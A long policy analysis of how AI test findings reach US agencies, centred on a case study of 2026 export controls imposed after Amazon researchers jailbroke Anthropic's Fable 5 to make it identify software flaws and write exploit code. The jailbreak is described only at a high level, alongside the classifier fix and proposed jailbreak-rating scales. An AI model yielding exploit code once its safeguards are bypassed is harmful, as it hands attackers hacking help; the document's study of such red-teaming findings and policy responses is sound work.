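Findings about foreign AI have a clearer route to the president than findings about American models. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for intelligence on foreign AI and also leads the Super Intelligence Force, and can therefore take a report on a Chinese model to the president without going through another agency. The plan's chip channel would also go directly to BIS.

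For an American model, the route depends largely on the type of danger. A finding about hacking can go through TRAINS, the NSA and Gold Eagle, and CISA is involved in all three. This part of the system works best because the finding reaches an agency that can act on it quickly.

The pathogen finding would be harder to get to an agency that can act on it. TRAINS could bring experts from NIH and the Energy Department's laboratories into the test, so some of the right scientists would know about the finding. The NSA would have no reason to designate the model unless it was also good at hacking, and Gold Eagle would have nothing to patch. The Super Intelligence Force would probably be interested, but its report may be two months away. None of the channels clearly leads from a biological test to BIS, the agency with the best chance of restricting the model quickly. Someone at CAISSI would have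 to contact BIS directly, and BIS would not have to reply.

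## Why findings travel slowly or stop

Even if someone at CAISI contacts BIS about the model that could help make a pathogen, the finding may be too secret to send, or the testers may have promised the developer not to share it. If the finding reaches BIS, the agency has no duty to act on it, may have nobody who can judge it, and may assume that another agency is already dealing with it. Most of these obstacles exist for good reasons, so removing them has drawbacks.

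### Secrecy

To see classified information, an official normally needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know" that information for the job. Agencies also keep classified information on networks separate from the internet. If the pathogen test used classified data, the tester couldn't email the result to a licensing officer at BIS. The tester would have to find someone there with the right clearance, establish that this person needs the result, and send it over a network both can use.

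The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had held relevant intelligence without combining it. For example, the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but it hadn't distributed the information and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency sent information through a channel few people could access, or rules prevented it from sharing information that someone had requested.

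The commission objected that need-to-know rules assume an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials risked criminal or disciplinary penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little. Both problems could easily affect AI findings. For example, a chemist who discovers that a model can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent may never think to tell the officials who license exports.

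Egan and colleagues use the 9/11 case to argue for better coordination on AI, but the comparison is imperfect. The government already had the intelligence in 2001, whereas Egan and colleagues point out elsewhere that by default it can't see what frontier AI companies are developing. If nobody in government has tested a model, the agencies have nothing to share with one another.

Much of the intelligence before 9/11 meant little until someone combined it with other pieces. An AI test result, by contrast, usually comes from one team that knows what it has found. The team may need help working out the consequences, but its main problem is getting the finding to someone who can act.

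There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. An adversary who learns that a certain model is good at designing pathogens knows which model to steal. CSET adds that temporary ambiguity about a new capability can give policymakers time to prepare a response, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries and prevent people outside government from helping.

The commission's remedy was to separate the content of a report from the sources and methods behind it, so that more people could read the content. This works less well for AI, because the content can itself be dangerous. But BIS needs to know only which model provided steps for making a pathogen, how reliable the steps were and when the developer plans to release the model, not the steps themselves. Testers could put that information in a short version for more readers, though even the short version might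 have to stay classified.

Some classified networks also lack the computing power to run advanced models. In 2025, US Central Command, which oversees military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Commercial data centres built that year often had tens of thousands of these chips. An agency that wanted to repeat a classified test before acting on the result might have had to wait for computing power.

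Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a finding has led to no action. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the unpublished August framework for testing models. The White House's cyber office later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

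### Promises to companies

Testers may also have to withhold a finding because they promised the developer confidentiality. The America First Policy Institute reports that CAISI has nondisclosure agreements with leading developers, including OpenAI and xAI.

When CAISI announced its May 2026 agreements, it said they supported information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI capabilities within government. It didn't say in the announcement whether it could give a result to BIS as grounds for restricting the model. A developer that had signed up for help with its product would probably object to that.

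Under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, early-access terms can cover how officials use a model as well as what they disclose. Limits on use could matter as much as limits on disclosure. If officials had promised to use their access only to help secure a model, BIS might learn about a dangerous capability but be unable to cite it when imposing a licence requirement, and would need other evidence.

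Individual testers face a legal risk too. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation commits a crime. Employees can often lawfully give such information to another agency for official purposes. But a tester who isn't sure whether a particular transfer is lawful has a reason to wait for a lawyer's advice, and the model may be released before that advice arrives.

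Testers might try to get around these limits by leaving out the developer's name. A report without the name could be enough for CISA, which can warn hospitals about a type of attack without naming the model that makes it easier. But BIS couldn't use the report, because it can't send an is-informed letter to an unnamed company. Kolt and colleagues recommend hiding developers' names from competitors and outside experts, but not from government offices that can keep the information secure.

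They also suggest that a developer could tell only some government offices about a dangerous capability. This would make sharing safer for the developer, but the developer could also leave out the one office with the power to restrict its model.

Abolishing these promises would be a mistake, because companies that are already reluctant to share could withhold their unreleased models. The secrets also need protection from outsiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers. Each additional agency that keeps a copy gives attackers another system to target.

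### No duty to ask, wait or explain

Policy agencies don't have to explain why they ignored a finding. No public rule generally requires them to ask CAISI for one before acting on an AI model, and if CAISI is already testing the model, they don't have to wait for the result.

The NSA's duty to consult before designating a covered frontier model is a limited exception, because it doesn't cover what other agencies do about the model afterwards. The AI Action Plan does even less to connect regulators with testers. It directs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A regulator that explored the idea and rejected it would still have followed the plan.

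If a company told BIS that a rival's model can help make a pathogen, BIS could restrict foreign access the same day without asking CAISI whether the claim was true. CAISI might have tested the model a month earlier and found its instructions useless. BIS could also fail to act on a well-supported warning from CAISI. That mistake is harder to spot because there might be no record of whether an official rejected the warning or never read it.

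There are good arguments against making agencies wait for test results. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, CISA may need to order repairs before anyone has finished a laboratory test. A duty to wait would also let testers block a decision by working slowly. And a policy agency may reasonably reject a sound technical finding, for example because a restriction might do more harm to an ally's hospitals than to any attacker.

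These arguments are weaker against a duty to ask, which might take only a phone call, and weaker still against a duty to explain a decision afterwards. Written explanations could reveal secrets or help a company sue, so officials might make them too vague to be useful. But a classified two-paragraph note would at least show that someone had read the finding.

A duty in an executive order would also be hard for outsiders to enforce. Executive Order 14409 and the June memorandum both include the common disclaimer that they create no rights enforceable in court against the government. If an agency skipped a required consultation, it would mostly be up to the White House to object.

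Even a clear instruction can produce very little. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update. Officials released a draft in late 2024, but Egan and colleagues found no final version as of November 2025.

### Too few specialists

A BIS official who receives the pathogen finding has to judge whether it justifies disrupting a company's business. That requires some understanding of AI testing and biology. Without it, the official may take an alarming score at face value or put the report aside because it is confusing.

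The government has trouble hiring people with this expertise because AI companies pay much more. Egan and colleagues compared salaries at NIST and OpenAI in 2025. The highest-paid role in NIST's budget for AI evaluations, which covered CAISI's predecessor, paid $164,000 a year. A job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity.

Pay caps explain only part of this gap. The General Schedule, which covers most federal professionals, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025, about $31,000 more than NIST's best-paid evaluation role, so NIST might have been able to offer more if it had the money. But even the maximum was below the bottom of OpenAI's range.

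The comparison also concerns the testers, and there is less evidence about the agencies that receive their findings. Those agencies hire under many of the same rules and may appeal less to researchers who want to work on advanced models all day. The America First Policy Institute reports that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees and was getting more and more requests from other agencies, including the intelligence agencies. The requests suggest that even agencies with large technical workforces needed outside help with AI. An official who doesn't understand a finding may therefore have to wait for CAISI's small, busy staff to explain it.

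The rules that make hiring difficult have a purpose. Competitive hiring procedures are meant to prevent favouritism. Conflict-of-interest rules often require people who join the government from AI companies to sell most of their shares in the industry. This is expensive for them, but an official who decides whether to restrict a model shouldn't profit from the decision.

Politics can make the sacrifice look even worse. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to lead CAISI in 2026, but the administration pushed Burns out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Other researchers have probably noticed, and some may be less willing to take government jobs as a result.

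The administration is trying to bring in more specialists. Through its US Tech Force programme, it plans to place about 1,000 people in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, and the America First Policy Institute expects most large agencies to get teams of 30 to 40. In the June memorandum, the White House also told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, and ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts.

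These programmes could help a lot if the recruits work in the offices that receive findings. A Tech Force team that spends two years building chatbots for its department won't help an export official judge a pathogen test. Because terms are short, some recruits will also leave soon after they learn whom to call.

### When everyone owns part of the problem

An official who understands the finding may still assume that acting on it is another agency's job. BIS can restrict exports, the Department of Health and Human Services has expertise in disease, and Homeland Security prepares for attacks, so each could reasonably expect another to take the lead.

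In cybersecurity, for example, the companies most likely to notice a distillation attack are poorly connected to the agencies that can respond to it. In such an attack, one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. American developers can block suspicious accounts but have little power over the people abroad who run them. The intelligence agencies have the authority to monitor those people and disrupt their operations, but the America First Policy Institute argues that the agencies lack a clear motivation to do so and don't deal with the industry often enough.

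The June memorandum's partnerships with AI companies partly address this because they cover distillation. But four officials share the task, and the White House told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". Two officials could call the same company in the same week, or none could call because each thought another had.

Responsibility under Executive Order 14409 is also hard to follow. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for designing the voluntary testing framework. The Congressional Research Service listed the order's tasks with the lead agency first, and it put work on a voluntary framework under two entries, one beginning with the NSA and the other with the Treasury. If Congress's researchers can't identify a single lead, a tester with an urgent finding may struggle to do so too. When officials finished the framework in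 August, they assigned the reviews to a mix of administration officials instead of one agency, according to Nolan. At the time, officials also disagreed about which office should run model evaluations.

The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem among the intelligence agencies. In its report, excerpted in *How to do it?*, the commission wrote that "no one was firmly in charge" and able to assign responsibilities across agencies. It described cooperation as one agency defining the problem and asking others for help, and joint action as agencies defining the problem and the options together from the start. If BIS alone defined the problem raised by the pathogen finding, it might see mainly a question about foreign access. If health officials were involved from the start, the agencies might notice that Americans could misuse the model too.

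Unclear ownership can also lead an agency to act without telling the others. Suppose CISA has arranged for a developer to use its new model to find flaws in hospital software. If BIS restricts foreigners' access to the model without warning CISA, the developer may have to take its foreign engineers off the project.

Giving a single agency all the responsibility would create other problems. No agency has all the necessary expertise, and one working alone might miss a mistake that others would have caught. A new agency might not help either. The 9/11 Commission advised against creating a new domestic intelligence agency, partly because adding another agency would make sharing information even harder. It would probably be easier to keep the existing agencies and decide in advance which one leads on each type of danger.

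### What money can fix

More money would help most with the shortage of specialists. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year for CAISI, and the America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million. Either sum would help CAISI, which does the testing, explain its findings to other agencies. BIS and the health department would need their own funding to hire people who could question those findings.

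Congress could also pay for computers on classified networks. The June memorandum called for a plan to give national security agencies more computing power, including a range for testing AI, but the range depends on Congress funding it. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse may need money too, since the Treasury didn't specifically request any for it in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

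The limits on what agencies can pay AI experts are partly legal. Federal employees on the General Schedule generally can't receive more than $250,600 a year, including bonuses. The government's personnel office can approve higher pay for critical positions, so it could do this for some AI experts without a new law. Congress would have to pass a law to create a separate government-wide hiring system for AI experts with its own pay scale.

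The president could deal with much of the rest by issuing orders. Presidents set most of the rules on classified information, and can tell agencies to consult CAISSI, record their reasons for rejecting its findings and accept a lead agency for each danger. These orders would cost little and could take effect quickly, but they could also end quickly, as the reporting duties of 2024 did. Congress could make such duties last longer by writing them into law. It would also have to legislate to give CAISSI a permanent legal basis, or to protect companies from liability when they share safety information, as Kolt and colleagues propose.

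The promises to companies are the exception, because CAISI may be able to renegotiate many of them, as it already has with OpenAI and Anthropic. It could ask developers to agree in advance which agencies may receive an urgent finding and what those agencies may do with it. Some developers would probably agree to share findings with CISA but not with BIS.

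## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company released them. It withdrew the controls on 30 June. Most of the usual obstacles to getting a finding to officials hardly mattered here. A warning about Fable 5's safeguards reached the Treasury secretary on 11 June, and the controls followed about a day later. The case is therefore good evidence of what officials do with a finding once they have it.

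### Before the release

Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model in April under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it to 12 American companies, and later about 40 more, so that they could repair their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

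*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic cut off the company's access. The NSA was still pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before anyone had reported a problem with Fable 5.

Other officials were helping Anthropic prepare the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release.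 If so, one part of the government approved it while another was arguing for controls.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle give anyone something close to Mythos 5.

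According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model within days of the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The model was public for only three days, so the test probably took place just before or just after the release. The article doesn't give the results.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

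Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, began testing Fable 5 after the launch. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. With the right prompts, they could get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. The warning reached the cabinet quickly in part because Jassy already had a call booked with the White House.

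A more dramatic claim was spreading the same day. Senator Mark Warner had said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4* attributes this version to a series of misunderstandings and adds that some people inside the government got carried away by it, although the underlying result was important. The claim shows how a finding can be exaggerated as people repeat it, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the decision on Fable 5.

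On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other available models, but this did not persuade the officials.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic could have doubted that the problem was serious and still agreed to work on it.

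Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models worldwide.

Lutnick signed the letter but may not have had the most influence over it. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions about Mythos. The list includes Kessler, the head of BIS, but nobody from CAISI.

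Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was probably not the only reason for the controls, because it doesn't explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to a second concern, that people in China might get access to the technology or copy it through distillation. This would also explain the choice of an export control, which does nothing about jailbreaks by Americans.

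### Eighteen days under the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and on Monday Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. CAISI therefore had a clear role in the talks after the shutdown, whatever its role had been before.

By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think are currently impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that without such safeguards, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy," a condition that would be hard to test.

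Treasury Secretary Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles didn't usually handle AI policy day to day, but she had been receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent was thus important both in raising the alarm and in ending the dispute.

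On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the letter, in which he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with people who shouldn't have it. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

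The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order seems to make more sense if officials were worried about who had access than if they were mainly worried about safeguards, because they could vet a list of organisations much more easily than the general public.

BIS withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick again referred to diversion risks and said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied the government.

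### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic fixed the reported jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for potentially harmful requests and answers. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

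CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is the company's summary of CAISI's view, so it may leave out reservations. But if it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick sent the first letter.

Anthropic also gave the same tasks to other models to find out how much Amazon's technique would help an attacker. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that eight models, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these findings are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get.

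Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CAISI could easily check it if it had a copy of Amazon's report. The company's first public statement, on 12 June, was less complete than its later one. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and did not mention that the model had written exploit code. An official who knew about the exploit might reasonably have thought Anthropic was playing the problem down.

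Along with the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from Lutnick recorded some similar commitments, including one to report malicious activity.

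It is hard to tell how much the government gained from these promises, because Anthropic acknowledged that they partly reflected work it was already doing.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate jailbreaks. It proposed rating them by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Such a scale would have helped Bessent on 11 June, though officials should be cautious about relying on one that AI companies wrote for themselves.

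### Did CAISI's assessment matter?

Kessler defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, according to S&P Global. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

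According to Transformer, by contrast, CAISI was only peripherally involved, its evaluations seem to have had little influence, and senior officials and business leaders settled the matter among themselves.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. In the reported exchange, Kessler said assessment was CAISI's function, but did not say CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak or recommended the controls. Transformer accepts that CAISI probably tested the model. CAISI might have shown that the underlying model was extremely good at hacking, and officials might have had this in mind when Jassy called. The remaining disagreement is over whether officials would have made the same decision without CAISI's work.

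CAISI's records could largely settle this. They would show whether its staff had tried Amazon's technique before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, whether they had compared Fable 5 with other models, and who had received the results. If CAISI had warned BIS that the technique was dangerous, Kessler's account would look much stronger. If CAISI had reported that weaker models could do the same thing, officials either overrode its assessment or didn't read it. If nobody asked CAISI about the technique, officials can't have relied on its assessment when they treated the jailbreak as an emergency.

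BIS's file would also help. To use the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, the department had to find an unacceptable risk, so there may be a document that sets out its reasons and evidence. If the first draft dates from before 11 June, that would suggest that the dispute over the South Korean company had more to do with the decision than the jailbreak did.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for much of this evidence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

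The public evidence favors Transformer's account of the jailbreak. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which left little time to commission a test and discuss the results. Officials gave Anthropic no written evidence that day. CAISI's reported opinion of the original safeguards also makes it unlikely that its staff called for an emergency shutdown because those safeguards were weak.

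Kessler may still be right that the decision rested on some evaluation of risk. The NSA or other intelligence agencies could have assessed the danger of Chinese access, which would fit his mention of "dissemination" and Lutnick's later references to diversion. But in that case, the important assessment would not have come from the office Kessler named.

Kessler's written testimony never mentions the Anthropic controls, but it requests $11.7 million and 38 positions so that BIS can hire more engineers and technical experts to support its enforcement work (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). If some of those hires understand AI, they might be able to question a claim about a model before BIS acts on it.

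### The review of GPT-5.6

The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 very differently in the same weeks. OpenAI began showing the model to officials around late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. Officials therefore had time to examine the model before its public release.

Two White House offices, OSTP and the National Cyber Director's office, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to a limited group while they developed a way to test new models. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman also spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. According to the same source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

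OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. CAISI ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. The review took about six weeks from the first previews.

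OpenAI accepted the limits as the best path to a broad release within weeks. But it argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

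The White House denied that OpenAI had needed approval. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted," and said companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. This is correct under Executive Order 14409 but much less convincing as an account of what happened. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had warned Altman against releasing the model without government agencies' prior approval. Lutnick had also publicly used the word "approve" for Fable 5 a week before the denial.

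OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. But fear of BIS can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, which began before the Anthropic controls.

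The GPT-5.6 review was still a better way to use CAISI. CAISI's staff tested the model before the public release, the company's experts were available to correct misunderstandings, and customers didn't lose a product they were already using. However, the government never said publicly what result would have blocked the release, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were waiting for CAISI's findings or had already decided to allow the release after a delay.

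### Criticisms and the government's replies

Critics of the Anthropic controls objected first to the short notice. A company can't build and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so Anthropic's only realistic way to meet the deadline was to withdraw the models. An administration official replied that Anthropic had known someone could jailbreak Fable 5 and released it anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said so at launch, and people can jailbreak every other company's models too. Another official said the government's "hands were tied".

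Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. The complaint is hard to assess because the order's framework was voluntary and officials didn't finish it until August. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch, and it isn't clear what else officials thought the order required.

Critics also objected that the letter was private. Other developers could read it only because Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Just Security urged the department to publish guidance on the threat, how Anthropic could address it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses.

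Kessler answered that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether the administration would create public rules for the industry, he said, "I think that’s going to happen." The unpublished August framework did not fulfil that prediction.

Because the government published no facts, people speculated about its motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Some observers suspected the export controls were further punishment. A White House official said the two disputes were completely unrelated. The government could have made that claim more believable by publishing even a short comparison of Fable 5 with rival models, without revealing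 how the jailbreak worked.

The controls also hurt security, because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. The R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, called the controls "a bad idea applied badly", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks*.

There is a reasonable case for what the government did. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would justify intervention if it came from another technology, provided people could easily jailbreak the model. Officials didn't know on 12 June whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first of many. They could restore access later, as they did, but they couldn't undo a successful attack on a bank.

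This argument would be much stronger if checking the warning had taken weeks. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. CAISI could probably have made a rough version of that comparison within hours if someone had given it Amazon's report. Officials might have taken one more day to decide, and in the meantime they could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique as well as it could.

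### Which link was weak?

Amazon's researchers found a real gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic closed it. The finding was useful but incomplete, because officials still needed a comparison with other models to learn whether the gap gave attackers anything new.

Information reached officials quickly but unreliably. Bessent heard about the jailbreak within two days of the launch, but in a phone call from a chief executive rather than from the people who had found it. A less prominent company with the same evidence might have waited much longer to be heard. It is unclear whether CAISI's own results reached Bessent or Lutnick before the letter went out.

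The process probably failed most in how officials used the finding. The government had testers who could check the claim, but officials apparently imposed the controls without waiting for them. They had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action, and they chose a power better suited to keeping a model away from foreigners than to fixing its safeguards. If CAISI's records contain a warning about Amazon's technique from before the letter, officials would deserve less of the blame, and the testers would have to explain why they were so alarmed by something that Haiku 4.5 could also do.

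## Proposals for a standing route from testers to decision-makers

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury secretary quickly because Amazon's chief executive already had a call booked with the White House. A tester at CAISSI who finds a more serious problem can't count on that kind of access. Several think tanks have proposed permanent routes for findings, which differ mainly in who receives them and how much the recipient must do in response.

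### A lead agency with a working group

Egan and colleagues would split the job between two bodies. CAISI would become the lead agency on AI risks. It would test models, explain the results and pass them on, while other agencies kept their own specialists. A new working group on AI and national security would coordinate the response. OSTP and the National Security Council would lead it jointly, with members from the intelligence agencies, the military, homeland security, law enforcement and the regulators.

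With such a group, CAISSI could tell officials from BIS and the health department about the pathogen finding at the same meeting. Each agency would find it harder to assume that another was dealing with the problem. The government already has a council of agencies' chief AI officers, but it deals with how agencies adopt AI for their own work. Egan and colleagues think national security policy needs different people.

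Even as "lead agency," CAISI could not order BIS to do anything. The proposal also sets no deadline for the group to meet after a warning or for any member to respond to one.

The Super Intelligence Force somewhat resembles this working group, since it brings together senior officials from several agencies. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will examine how people report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. But its main known task is to write a report, which would be a natural place to recommend a permanent group.

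### The Cyber Response Group

Egan and colleagues want their working group to resemble the Cyber Response Group, which coordinates policy on major cyberattacks. The Cyber Response Group must predate the July 2016 presidential directive that they give as its origin, because in the *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the White House told staff to update the group's charter.

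Under the annex, the president's cybersecurity coordinator chaired the group. Senior officials from the main security agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury took part. The group met regularly and in emergencies. It wrote the government's policies for responding to attacks, received updates from the federal cyber centres and settled disputes that lower-level groups couldn't. When a decision needed more senior people, the group recommended options to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials.

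Each agency that regularly took part also had 90 days to write emergency procedures that listed its contacts and identified a trained senior executive to represent it. An AI group could copy this requirement with very little effort, and a tester with an urgent finding would then have a name and a phone number.

The government can set up a temporary Unified Coordination Group for a particular attack. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a review by Congress's audit office, lists the ways to start one: the Cyber Response Group or a more senior committee can order it, or any two agencies that usually take part can request it. An attack on critical infrastructure that could have catastrophic effects is also grounds for one. The two-agency rule would be especially useful for AI, because CAISI and the health department could call a meeting about a pathogen finding even if nobody at the White House had noticed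 it.

The government used this system after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, and the attackers got into nine federal agencies. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020 and made it public in December. On 13 December, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected devices. Three days later, officials announced a Unified Coordination Group, in which the FBI investigated the attackers, CISA helped the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated intelligence, with support from the NSA.

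The group met daily at first and later a few times a week. In April 2021 the government closed it, along with a similar group that dealt with an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) attributed the closures to a large increase in patching and a fall in the number of victims.

Officials from three of the four agencies told GAO that one central forum had helped. They also described problems that an AI group would probably face too. Agencies held information at different classification levels, which slowed sharing. Officials wanted a shared channel other than email, and one thought information should have gone out automatically instead of by hand.

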